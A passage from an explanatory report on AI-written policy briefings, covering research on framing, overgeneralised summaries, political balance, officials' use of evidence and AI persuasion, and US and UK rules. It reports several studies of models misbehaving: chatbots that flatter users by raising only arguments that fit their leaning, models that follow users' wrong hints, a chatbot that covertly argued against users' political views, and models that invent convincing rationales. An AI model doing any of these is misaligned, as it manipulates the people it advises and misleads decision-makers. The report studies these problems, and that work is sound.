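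Germani and Spitale suspect that the models were judging whether a position is what one would expect from its author. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) interprets the examples similarly, but notes that average ratings can't show how a model interpreted the author's identity.

If this explanation is right, models could misjudge responses to consultations. A bus operator who writes that ending cash fares would hurt passengers is arguing against its own interest, which is a reason to take the letter more seriously, but a model that marks down unexpected positions would take it less seriously. The study didn't include companies or charities, so this is only a possibility.

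Party names can similarly change how models judge real policy documents. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) describes a test in which models voted on parliamentary motions while researchers changed only the party named as the proposer. NorskGPT, a Norwegian model, was more likely to support a motion when it was attributed to the Socialist Left Party, but less likely when the same motion was attributed to a far-left or centre-right party. A test for a simple lean to the left or right could miss this pattern.

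In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), researchers swapped the names on social media posts by three Spanish party leaders and had models respond to the posts as different kinds of voters. The simulated voters viewed a post less favourably when it carried a rival's name, but the name of the leader closest to them politically usually made little difference. The paper warns against treating simulated voters as stand-ins for real ones, which matters for any ministry that plans to test an announcement this way.

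As a precaution, an official could remove the author's name from an argument before asking whether it is sound, then restore the name to judge whether the author has something to gain.

### Qualifications lost in summaries

The easiest words to cut when summarizing are often the ones that limit a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research. It looked for three ways of broadening a claim: dropping a limit on whom the claim covers, changing a past result into a present-tense statement, and turning a finding into advice.

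In one case, an abstract stated that its findings had implications for government communicators. Claude 2's summary advised those communicators to consider more formal designs, so a minister reading it would get a recommendation that the abstract doesn't contain.

Asking for accuracy made most models overgeneralize more often. The table gives the share of 100 summaries of medical abstracts with a broader claim than the original, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

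| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

People also exaggerate research. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad claim were almost five times higher in the models' summaries. But these experts write for other doctors, and the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with a university press office.

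The measure is also stricter than a minister would need. It counts "cash payers travelled less during the trial" and "cash payers travel less without cash fares" as different claims, although the second may be a reasonable conclusion from good evidence. The researchers didn't check whether the broader claims were justified. The distinction still matters in policy advice, because readers of the second sentence aren't told that it assumes the trial's result will hold elsewhere.

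One possible cause is that models overrate how convincing broad claims are. *Generics in science communication* reports that models rated scientific claims without a stated quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective", higher than the public or experts did. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect that training on people's preferences, which can make models overconfident, is a cause.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often models changed the framing of interviews and product reviews when summarising them. Most of the models tested did so in about 15 per cent of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5 per cent. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. If models also make complaints more neutral, a summary of an angry letter about cash fares could keep the facts but lose how much the issue mattered to the writer.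 *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a benchmark of news summaries by 27 models, found elevated levels of framing even in science and public health, where readers generally expect neutral language.

### Four ways of reading the same documents

How officials set up the software can also determine what a summary includes. Turobov and Coyle compared four methods on the same 63 United Nations documents about AI. The table is based on Leam's account.

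| Method | Result | Quotations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | Implicit relationships and assumptions that the models missed | Not recorded |
| ChatGPT following a written protocol, with people building the themes | 713 labels, 12 themes | Yes |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 labels, 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to 9 | Yes |
| A statistical model that grouped words | 14 rough topics | No |

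All four methods covered the same main subjects, such as human rights and security, so the choice of method probably matters more for minor themes. Overlooked groups are often minor themes. For example, if a script finds "children without bank cards" in 12 consultation responses and a later step merges it into "accessibility", the minister won't read about those children. Leam says more generally that whoever writes the rules for merging themes decides which themes exist.

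Turobov and Coyle recommend that an accountable official approve the choice, because no technical criterion settles it. For most work they prefer to have a model label passages and people build the themes, although ChatGPT sometimes ignored instructions or produced spurious output. A practical advantage of this method is that an official can compare each label with the quoted passage.

The comparison doesn't include an error rate for each method, and it used a GPT-4 model from 2024. *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024), a working paper on the ChatGPT method, describes the collection as policy documents and press releases. Letters from the public are less polished and more varied, so the methods might differ more on consultation responses.

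### Political even-handedness

If a model favours one party, the other party has good reason not to trust briefings written with it. OpenAI published a definition and test of political bias in 2025, which Fu and colleagues drew on for their checks. Their judges looked for ignored trade-offs, missing facts, loaded language and moral judgements that went beyond the evidence. They also placed each comment on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The test with Norwegian and other parliamentary motions instead measures whether a party's name changes a model's vote.

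A model could pass all of these tests and still leave out most of the people a policy would hurt. In the air quality example, the news item mentions investors in renewable energy and manufacturers with higher costs. A comment that treated both facts fairly would have no missing side, but it could still omit workers whose factory might close, families who would pay more for the factory's products, and people with asthma who live next to it. The item mentions none of these people, so the judges had no reason to look for them.

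Balance between parties helps even less when the parties agree. If both main parties want to end cash fares, a model can report their positions accurately without mentioning anyone who pays in cash. A briefing that names nobody could appear perfectly neutral, with a score of zero on the left–right scale.

Treating two sides equally can also misrepresent the evidence. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists "false balance" as a form of slant, alongside choosing sources from one side and attributing opinions to unnamed experts. If nine studies find that older passengers travel less after cash fares end and one weak study finds no change, giving each conclusion a paragraph gives the weak study too much weight. A fair account of who loses may also help one party more than the other because that party campaigns on the issue. Developers who train a model only to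 avoid seeming partisan could teach it to leave the losers out.

A test for policy advice should therefore score political balance and recall of affected groups separately. DOCKETBench and PolicyCast already measure recall, in different ways. Researchers could have a left-leaning and a right-leaning user ask about the same policies to see whether recall changes.

### How far the results apply to briefings

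Only the parliamentary motions, UN documents and Spanish leaders' posts came from real politics or government. Fu and colleagues, like Germani and Spitale, used realistic policy subjects, but models wrote the texts. FramingQA, DeFrame, the survival vote and the fictional worlds used quiz questions or invented choices. The studies of summaries used research, news, interviews and reviews.

The quiz questions have correct answers, so they can show that a change of wording caused a mistake and not just a different answer. The same weakness is reasonable to expect in policy work, because models followed users' hints in law, medicine and finance as well as in comments on policy. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because the models in FramingQA could write only a few tokens and had no room to reason. A briefing gives a model space to consider both sides, but also more places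 to omit something.

Results on one test don't reliably predict results on another. DeepSeek's models were the least sensitive to wording in the survival vote, but DeepSeek Reasoner was the most sensitive to an author's nationality. A department should be wary of a single score for resistance to framing.

Newer models are better in some respects. In FramingQA, the larger models in each family were more consistent when a question suggested a wrong answer. Three recent Claude models resisted users' wrong suggestions, but two GPT-5.6 models in the same test did not. Most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested broadened claims more than the older ones did, though Claude models did so least in both generations. The newest models in that study date from early 2025, so it doesn't show how current models summarise research.

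A department can run its own test fairly cheaply. An official could send a model the same facts about cash fares 20 times with a neutral question and 20 times with a note that the minister wants to end them, then count how many replies mention each affected group. If children appear in 14 of the neutral replies and five of the other 20, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 100 tests. In that case, she should use the neutral question and combine the lists of affected groups from several replies, because six of the 20 neutral replies still left children out.

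## Experiments with people who receive AI advice or uncertain evidence

Suppose an official combines those lists and hands the minister a briefing that mentions children, gives the loss for each cash payer and says that between 10,000 and 30,000 people may stop using the buses. The extra details help only if the minister reads them and weighs them sensibly. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned real ministers the short reply or the long one and compared their decisions. But researchers have tested how officials react to ranges and large numbers, how hedged answers affect trust, and how easily a chatbot can change people's minds.

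### How officials react to study results

Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. People like these may write the briefings that ministers read, since ministers often have no time for research papers.

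Participants first guessed how much a programme, such as payments to families who send their children to school, would raise enrolment. They then saw results from two more studies, with wide, narrow or no ranges, and guessed again. If someone first expected a rise of 2 points, then saw results averaging 4 and changed their guess to 3, they had given the new evidence a weight of one half.

Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad news. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the ranges, but this was statistically clear in only one of three analyses. The data are noisy, and only 55 per cent of the answers implied a weight between 0 and 1, as a careful reader's would. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1. Her range for the true effect would be 2.2 points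 wide when it should be 3.2.

The policymakers knew less about the programmes than the researchers did, but they expected larger effects and were more certain of them. A minister who already feels sure about cash fares might need more than one line about uncertainty.

In a follow-up with 877 online workers, people responded more to the precision of a result when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent range. An official with survey results could therefore include the sample size in that line, as in "between 10,000 and 30,000, from a survey of 300 passengers".

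Local officials in the United States paid even less attention to the quality of evidence. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 of them tables comparing two invented programmes, such as programmes to reduce evictions, and asked which they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of each programme.

| Change in the table | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
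|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | +8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points (could be chance) |

Officials' recommendations also depended on how the effect was worded. In the eviction example, a fall from 6 to 4.5 per cent can be described as a fall of 1.5 percentage points or of 25 per cent. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the percentage change than when they saw the change in percentage points.

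Some tables showed that a programme worked less well for Black participants or for another vulnerable group. Spohn and colleagues report that effect size mattered more than three times as much as any other feature, so this information can have changed recommendations by at most about 9 points. This only partly tests whether officials care about losers, because a group that gains nothing from a programme is not necessarily worse off. Only 0.7 per cent of the officials the researchers emailed took part, so the sample is also far from typical.

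### Twice the effect, a quarter more value

Officials may notice a number without reacting in proportion to it. In Toma and Bell (2022), *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, US federal employees read about six hypothetical programmes and stated the most they would pay for each from their department's budget. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it improved the final outcome or only a step towards it. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that helped to run the experiment, reports in its summary, *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, that the sample was 192 employees from 22 agencies.

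Toma and Bell measured an elasticity of 0.33, meaning that officials valued a programme roughly 0.33 per cent more when its impact rose by 1 per cent. Doubling the impact therefore raised the programme's value to them by only about a quarter. If the minister reacted to losses in the same way, she would treat 120,000 losers as only about a quarter worse than 60,000. The experiment covered benefits, though, and people may react differently to losses.

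Some of this may reflect preference, since an official can get credit for launching a programme whatever its size. But two simple aids changed the valuations. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, so officials valued a programme about half as much again when its impact doubled. Converting a programme's total cost into a yearly cost per person raised the elasticity by 0.20, although officials could have calculated that figure themselves.

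These results support putting the options side by side in a table, as in the earlier examples, and giving the gain or loss for each person as well as the total. Reading that each cash payer loses £100 and each card payer gains £10 may influence the minister more than reading that the total loss is £6 million and the total gain is £9.4 million.

### Trials of AI with officials

The officials in those experiments read evidence that people had prepared. Newer studies examine whether officials want AI to prepare their evidence and whether they work better when it does.

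In *GenAI*, Burlacu reports that 813 Italian policymakers strongly disliked research summaries written entirely by AI, even after allowing for the savings in money and time. When cost and delivery time were the same, they preferred an AI summary that experts had reviewed to one written by experts alone. Telling them that researchers had tested the model against human experts made them more willing to accept AI.

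In the design set out in *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli, 2025), the policymakers each imagined having three months to develop a policy and chose eight times between descriptions of summaries, without reading any summaries. People who reject an AI summary in a survey may still use one when a minister wants an answer by the next morning.

In studies of actual work, the effect of AI assistance varies with the task. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, a chatbot made benefit caseworkers 40 per cent more accurate on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. By contrast, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which people who used generative AI for a data task produced work that scored 12 per cent lower and didn't finish significantly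 faster. A distributional analysis of cash fares is more like the data task than like a question about benefit rules, which usually has a correct answer in a manual.

Training can change what people ask AI to do. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a study of judges who used the assistant JudgeGPT. About a fifth of their requests asked it to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning. Trained judges used it more for editing and summarising, and asked fewer of the broad legal questions on which models are more likely to make things up.

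None of these results shows whether officials make better policy decisions with AI advice. A trial in Sri Lanka, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, may provide some evidence on how officials use research, but it runs until January 2028. It is designed to give people in economic policymaking access to an AI platform that draws on past evaluations. Arinaitwe Makaaru (2026) plans a trial in Uganda, *BRIDGE Trial*, to test how the framing of evidence and the choice of messenger affect senior officials' use of it.

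### What stating uncertainty does to trust

In 2020 van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, in which they added statements of uncertainty to facts about subjects such as migration and global warming. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from uncertainty stated in words, and numerical ranges reduced trust less. This is relevant to advisers, who may leave out a range for fear that the minister will stop trusting the rest of the briefing.

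So an adviser who writes "between 10,000 and 30,000 people may stop using the buses" should lose less trust than one who writes "there is some uncertainty about passenger numbers", and also gives the reader more information. The participants were members of the public who judged facts and didn't have to act on them.

Trusting an AI model less can help people answer questions more accurately. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right, because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

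Hedging helps most when it matches how confident the model is in each answer. In a 2025 paper, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. With the models' usual explanations, readers overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, readers' estimates improved and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones.

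The effect of length is a problem for the proposal, because describing losers and unknowns makes a reply longer. A minister might put more trust in the longer reply about cash fares, including the parts the model guessed, just because it looks thorough. An experiment that compared only the short and long replies couldn't separate this effect from the effect of the content. It would need a third reply, as long as the long one, with more detail about boarding times instead of losers and unknowns.

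Labelling a text as AI-written doesn't seem to make readers much more careful. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, most of whom believed the label they saw. Messages about public policies changed their views by almost 10 points, and it made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

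### Chatbots that try to persuade

In conversations, the amount of information seems to matter more for persuasion than a confident tone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for positions on British policy issues. Elite debaters who had prepared for the topics raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

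AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. AI hedged less than people, but adjusting for this and for its use of emphatic words didn't reduce its advantage.

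If the same applies to briefings, a model could persuade a minister by listing many effects, even without evidence for them. An official should therefore delete the claims that nobody can support.

In another of the experiments, AI persuaded people to give about 21p more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later, but that fading would do little to protect a minister who decides the next morning.

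Covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use is much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case shifted views by 0.49 points. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert persuasion, which could have been due to chance, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

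The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the platform, 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A minister's office that asks for a page about cash fares has already raised the subject, so a slanted answer would reach the minister every time.

A smaller test in the same study is closer to a briefing. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced account of pros and cons. Those who got the favourable view ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is good evidence that leaving out the drawbacks changes opinions, at least among members of the public who have no decision to make.

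### Why a confident recommendation can carry extra weight

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. The paper adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. A minister with a dozen briefings to read in an evening is therefore less likely to notice that a recommendation relies on a figure nobody has measured.

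An impressive result can also make the evidence for it look better than it is. Spohn and colleagues found that officials rated a study as more rigorous when the programme had a large effect, even when nothing else about the study differed. A headline gain of £6 million might similarly make a reader think someone had carefully counted the cash payers.

A chatbot's agreement can also mislead. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed choices with a chatbot, including whether to support public policies. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. A minister who wants to end cash fares could take such a reply as independent confirmation, even though it largely reflected her own leaning.

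According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the software's design and whether people have to answer for the result. Ministers answer to parliament and the press for their decisions, which may make them more careful than paid survey participants.

### The empty chair

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a tool for bringing overlooked groups into a discussion. They used it at a three-day assembly where 19 students recommended ways to make their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered, and most were already keen on the subject. No staff or neighbours of the university took part.

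In four small groups, the students spent half an hour drafting questions for an expert panel while the software transcribed what they said. GPT-4o then used the transcript to invent three people the decisions might affect, such as a building maintenance worker or a small local business owner. The students picked one and read what that person might disagree with or find missing. They could also ask for a question from that person's point of view. This took another half hour.

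The students liked it. On what appears to be a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives, 5.83 for being engaging and thought-provoking, and 5.61 for usefulness. The generated questions scored lowest, at 5.42, because some were too general or repeated what the group had already written.

The groups did not pursue most of those questions, but a few changed the final list. One simulated business owner asked how the university could help small businesses become sustainable without extra costs. A group then proposed asking the panel whether smaller institutions had affordable ways to become sustainable, with the economic effects on small businesses in mind. Another group added a question about how the university's policies might affect nearby businesses.

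One student feared that the tool could stifle diverse voices by "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it list missing points instead of presenting them as complete people. Others liked the detailed biographies because they made the concerns feel real. The first student's worry is serious because an organiser who can generate a simulated business owner in seconds has less reason to invite a real one. Fulay and Roy didn't ask real business owners or university staff whether the simulated ones represented them well.

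The students' reported empathy for people with different views on sustainability also rose, from 5.47 before the assembly to 6.11 after the session. The tool may not have caused the increase, because the students had also heard from experts and talked to one another between the two surveys. There was no control group that did everything except use the tool, so researchers can't tell how much empathy would have risen without it.

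The same problem affects the questions. Their wording closely follows the tool's suggestions, so the students may well have got them from there. But every group also had an extra half hour to talk and might have thought of local businesses without help. Fulay and Roy suggest comparing the tool with a role-playing exercise. With random assignment and many more than four groups, such a comparison could show whether the model added anything.

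The trial suggests that this approach could help a minister's office find questions to ask. The facilities worker and the business owner were plausible people to ask about, and the students could then have looked for real people in those positions.

### From the public to officials

Studies that tested both officials and the public have found similar weaknesses in the two groups, though not always of the same size. Toma and Bell found an elasticity of 0.21 among 500 members of the public and 0.33 among officials, and simple aids helped both groups. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between policymakers and online workers in their bias towards good news or their neglect of wide ranges, but they had too few policymakers to detect a small difference.

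Training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to over-reliance than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which could explain the difference, but the kind of person who chooses a military academy could also explain it. Identifying a target also has a correct answer, while deciding how much weight to give 60,000 people who lose from a policy does not.

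An official may also have reasons that survey participants lack to ignore a good briefing. She may know that the minister has already promised the bus operators a decision, or that her promotion depends on delivering it. Experiments on the public are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect on officials, but not to its size.

### Do caveats get ignored or cause delay?

Critics of the proposal can find support in the experiments. The American local officials barely reacted to statistical significance, and many of Vivalt and Coville's participants seemed to treat wide ranges as narrower than they were. So a paragraph of caveats at the end of a briefing could well have no effect.

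But ranges did change how people divided real money. In another part of Vivalt and Coville's experiment, 308 people split a budget between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Some saw results for cash transfers with a range of 2 points either side, and others saw the same results with a range of 5 points either side. Those who saw the wider range gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less of the budget. This was similar in size to the 7.1 percentage point increase when the results were 1 point better.

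This might be because the two experiments presented uncertainty differently. The local officials saw it as one of 15 rows in a table, sometimes as a p-value, a statistical measure that many people find hard to interpret. The people dividing the budget saw a few results with their ranges and had little else to read. If that is the reason, an adviser should give the minister the one or two unknowns that could change her decision and put them next to the figures they affect.

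Officials value evidence about decisions they have to make. In an experiment with 900 Brazilian municipal officials, participants were willing to pay about $36 on average to learn the results of a study of an early childhood programme, according to a research brief from Columbia Business School. This shows demand for results, though not necessarily for caveats about them.

The worry about delay also has some support, because people who saw the wider range gave 5.7 percentage points more of the budget to further research. They may have been avoiding a decision, but they may also have judged well, since research is worth more when effects are less certain. Vivalt and Coville roughly estimate that people who interpreted the wide ranges correctly would have cut cash transfers by 14.5 points, not 8.4. If so, the participants were not cautious enough, though the estimate depends on assumptions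 that the researchers are reluctant to rely on heavily.

In that experiment, any money for research came out of the programmes' budgets, so participants could see that waiting cost money. A minister who asks for another review of cash fares may see no such cost, and could be more tempted to wait than the participants were.

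## Rules, guidance and a worked briefing

Governments and AI companies have already written rules on how models should handle uncertainty. Most require a model to state what is unknown, but hardly any require it to list the people who would lose from a policy.

### American procurement rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful and "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily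 see them.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on both principles, whatever the agency plans to use the model for, including drafting regulations. National security systems are exempt. Agencies had until March 2026 to give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. An official could report a draft that presents a shaky forecast as certain, but would have a weaker case against one that leaves out shift workers, because neither principle mentions the people a policy affects.

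Vought's memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies are now applying it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed it on to its own buyers in May. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a Pentagon memo of 20 October that calls compliance mandatory and provides contract wording.

Agencies check compliance mostly by reading documents, and they don't have to test a model's calibration. A vendor must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guides for users and a contact for complaints. An agency can also ask how the model scored on ambiguous questions and what instructions it has for handling incomplete information. A vendor that doesn't correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

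The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, has since softened the wording. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factually and objectively, and the duty to acknowledge uncertainty remains. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the clause also covers office software with a built-in language model, so it could apply to the program an official uses to write a briefing.

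The clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she doesn't know exactly what this means and worries that officials could use it to turn away vendors over content they have decided is ideological. A cautious vendor might then train its model not to mention, unless asked, that a policy hurts a minority or low-paid group. There is no known case of this, and an official can reduce the risk by asking the model for a breakdown by group. The order allows judgements that the user prompts, and Circular A-4 already calls for such a breakdown.

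### The duty to give reasons

US agencies must justify their rules in court if someone challenges them, even if a model wrote the first draft. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a 1983 case about car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that a rule fails this test if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". Agencies must also answer significant comments. If night cleaners wrote that no bus runs early enough for them and the agency ignored their comments, a court could send the rule back.

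This duty protects overlooked groups better than the procurement rules do, but only if someone raises the point and someone sues. It doesn't cover private advice to a minister. A model could also make the duty easier to satisfy on paper by writing convincing reasons that no official actually had, as models sometimes did in the Romanian test.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher proposes that agencies treat a model like a junior employee whose work needs checking. He says they should not generate more text than staff can review, or use a model for tasks that take as much effort to check as to do. For summaries of comments, he suggests running the model on past rulemakings and comparing its results with the agency's own analysis. Ascher presents these proposals as provisional.

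Later checks may be difficult because drafts can disappear. Graham (2026) reports on guidance from August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. If an agency keeps only the final document, nobody can find out whether the model left out the losers or an official removed them.

### British guidance

British officials have guidance that is closer to the task. In an answer to Parliament recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026), the technology minister Ian Murray pointed to the AI Knowledge Hub, a government website with advice on prompts for drafting submissions to ministers. Officials must read the draft, make sure it is accurate and relevant, and verify its sources. These checks could catch a wrong figure for commuters, but they are less likely to reveal that the draft omits shift workers.

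The hub's prompts can also affect whether a draft covers the losers. One scans a project for financial, social and other consequences, while another drafts a briefing for senior people on a programme's key benefits. An official who uses only the second is asking about the benefits but not about who loses out.

It isn't clear how much authority the AI Knowledge Hub has. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the hub supersedes the AI Playbook, the government's guide from February 2025, but the hub's own page, *How-tos and resources*, says its material complements and updates the Playbook. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* still lists the Playbook among approved guidance for analysts. The hub asks contributors for practical summaries "instead of authoritative or comprehensive guidance".

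The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) has more on fairness. Teams must comply with equality law, and the framework suggests consulting affected communities when ethical principles conflict. It also recommends disclosing AI use in documents for readers inside and outside government. But it deals mainly with people an AI system might harm, for example by wrongly rejecting their benefit applications. Teams also assess themselves.

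Officials who draft legislation use AI most often to check and critique drafts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office*. Using AI this way may be better for finding missing groups than having a model write the first draft, because the official has to form her own view before the model reviews it.

### CRAFT

The CRAFT principles, which three researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa published in July 2026, come closest to requiring a search for overlooked groups. The letters stand for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, officials should stay able to work without the model, check its output, name a person who answers for the work, correct for missing groups and disclose how they used the model.

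For fairness, Fourie and colleagues ask officials to identify whom the model has probably under-represented, and then to look for information outside the model. Officials should do this when they collect, interpret and combine evidence, and when they draft the policy. For the congestion charge, an official might suspect that the training text contains many studies of commuters' travel times and very little written by night cleaners. She would then ring a cleaning company or a union instead of asking the model to simulate a cleaner.

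The principle doesn't cover all losers. Motorists who oppose a charge write a lot, so a model may represent them well even if they lose. An official also needs some idea of who is missing before she can look for them, and a model may be bad at identifying whom it has missed. Fourie and colleagues don't report a test of whether the principles improve policy documents, and nobody enforces them.

Their disclosure rule is useful for judging a model's influence. Under it, officials should disclose more when a model contributes to a document's substance than when it only corrects the grammar. A model that chose which groups to put in a table would have contributed to the substance, even if an official rewrote every sentence.

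### What developers ask of their own models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. On contested political questions, it should by default give balanced information in neutral language and not volunteer its own opinions, but it should avoid false balance. It should also take seriously the people who would object to what it does.

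The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does. When a subject has several viewpoints, models should give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. This is sensible for a scientific dispute, but in policy advice it could leave out people such as cash payers, who may have no published viewpoint.

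The companies test their own models, and an agency can't tell from a published document how well a model follows it. The documents can still matter in procurement, because the executive order lets vendors disclose specifications and evaluations to show where a model contains ideological judgements.

| Text | Losers | Overlooked groups | Unknowns | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and memo | No | No | Yes | Agencies, mainly from vendors' documents |
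| US contract clause | No | No | Yes | Agencies, which may test models |
| US duty to give reasons | If important to the rule | If someone raises them | If important to the rule | Courts, if someone sues |
| UK AI Knowledge Hub | No | No | Partly (factual errors) | The official using the model |
| UK Data and AI Ethics Framework | Partly (people an AI system harms) | Partly | Partly (limits of the data) | Teams themselves |
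| CRAFT | No | Yes | Partly (factual errors) | Nobody |
| Anthropic's constitution | No | Partly (people who would object) | Yes | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No | No | Yes | OpenAI |

The "No" entries under losers are less serious than they look, because officials are supposed to cover effects on groups under the Green Book and Circular A-4, whether or not a model writes the draft. But a model may not follow those documents unless an official includes them in the request.

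### Two briefings on the congestion charge

Here are two briefings that a model could write about the imaginary city's congestion charge. The first gives one recommendation.

> We recommend that the city adopt the congestion charge. It will make the city £4.6 million a year better off. Commuters will get to work faster and buses will run more quickly. Some drivers who start work early may face higher costs, and all forecasts are uncertain. The city should explain the benefits clearly to residents before the charge begins.

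The second uses the same evidence. It assumes that the city has surveyed only commuters.

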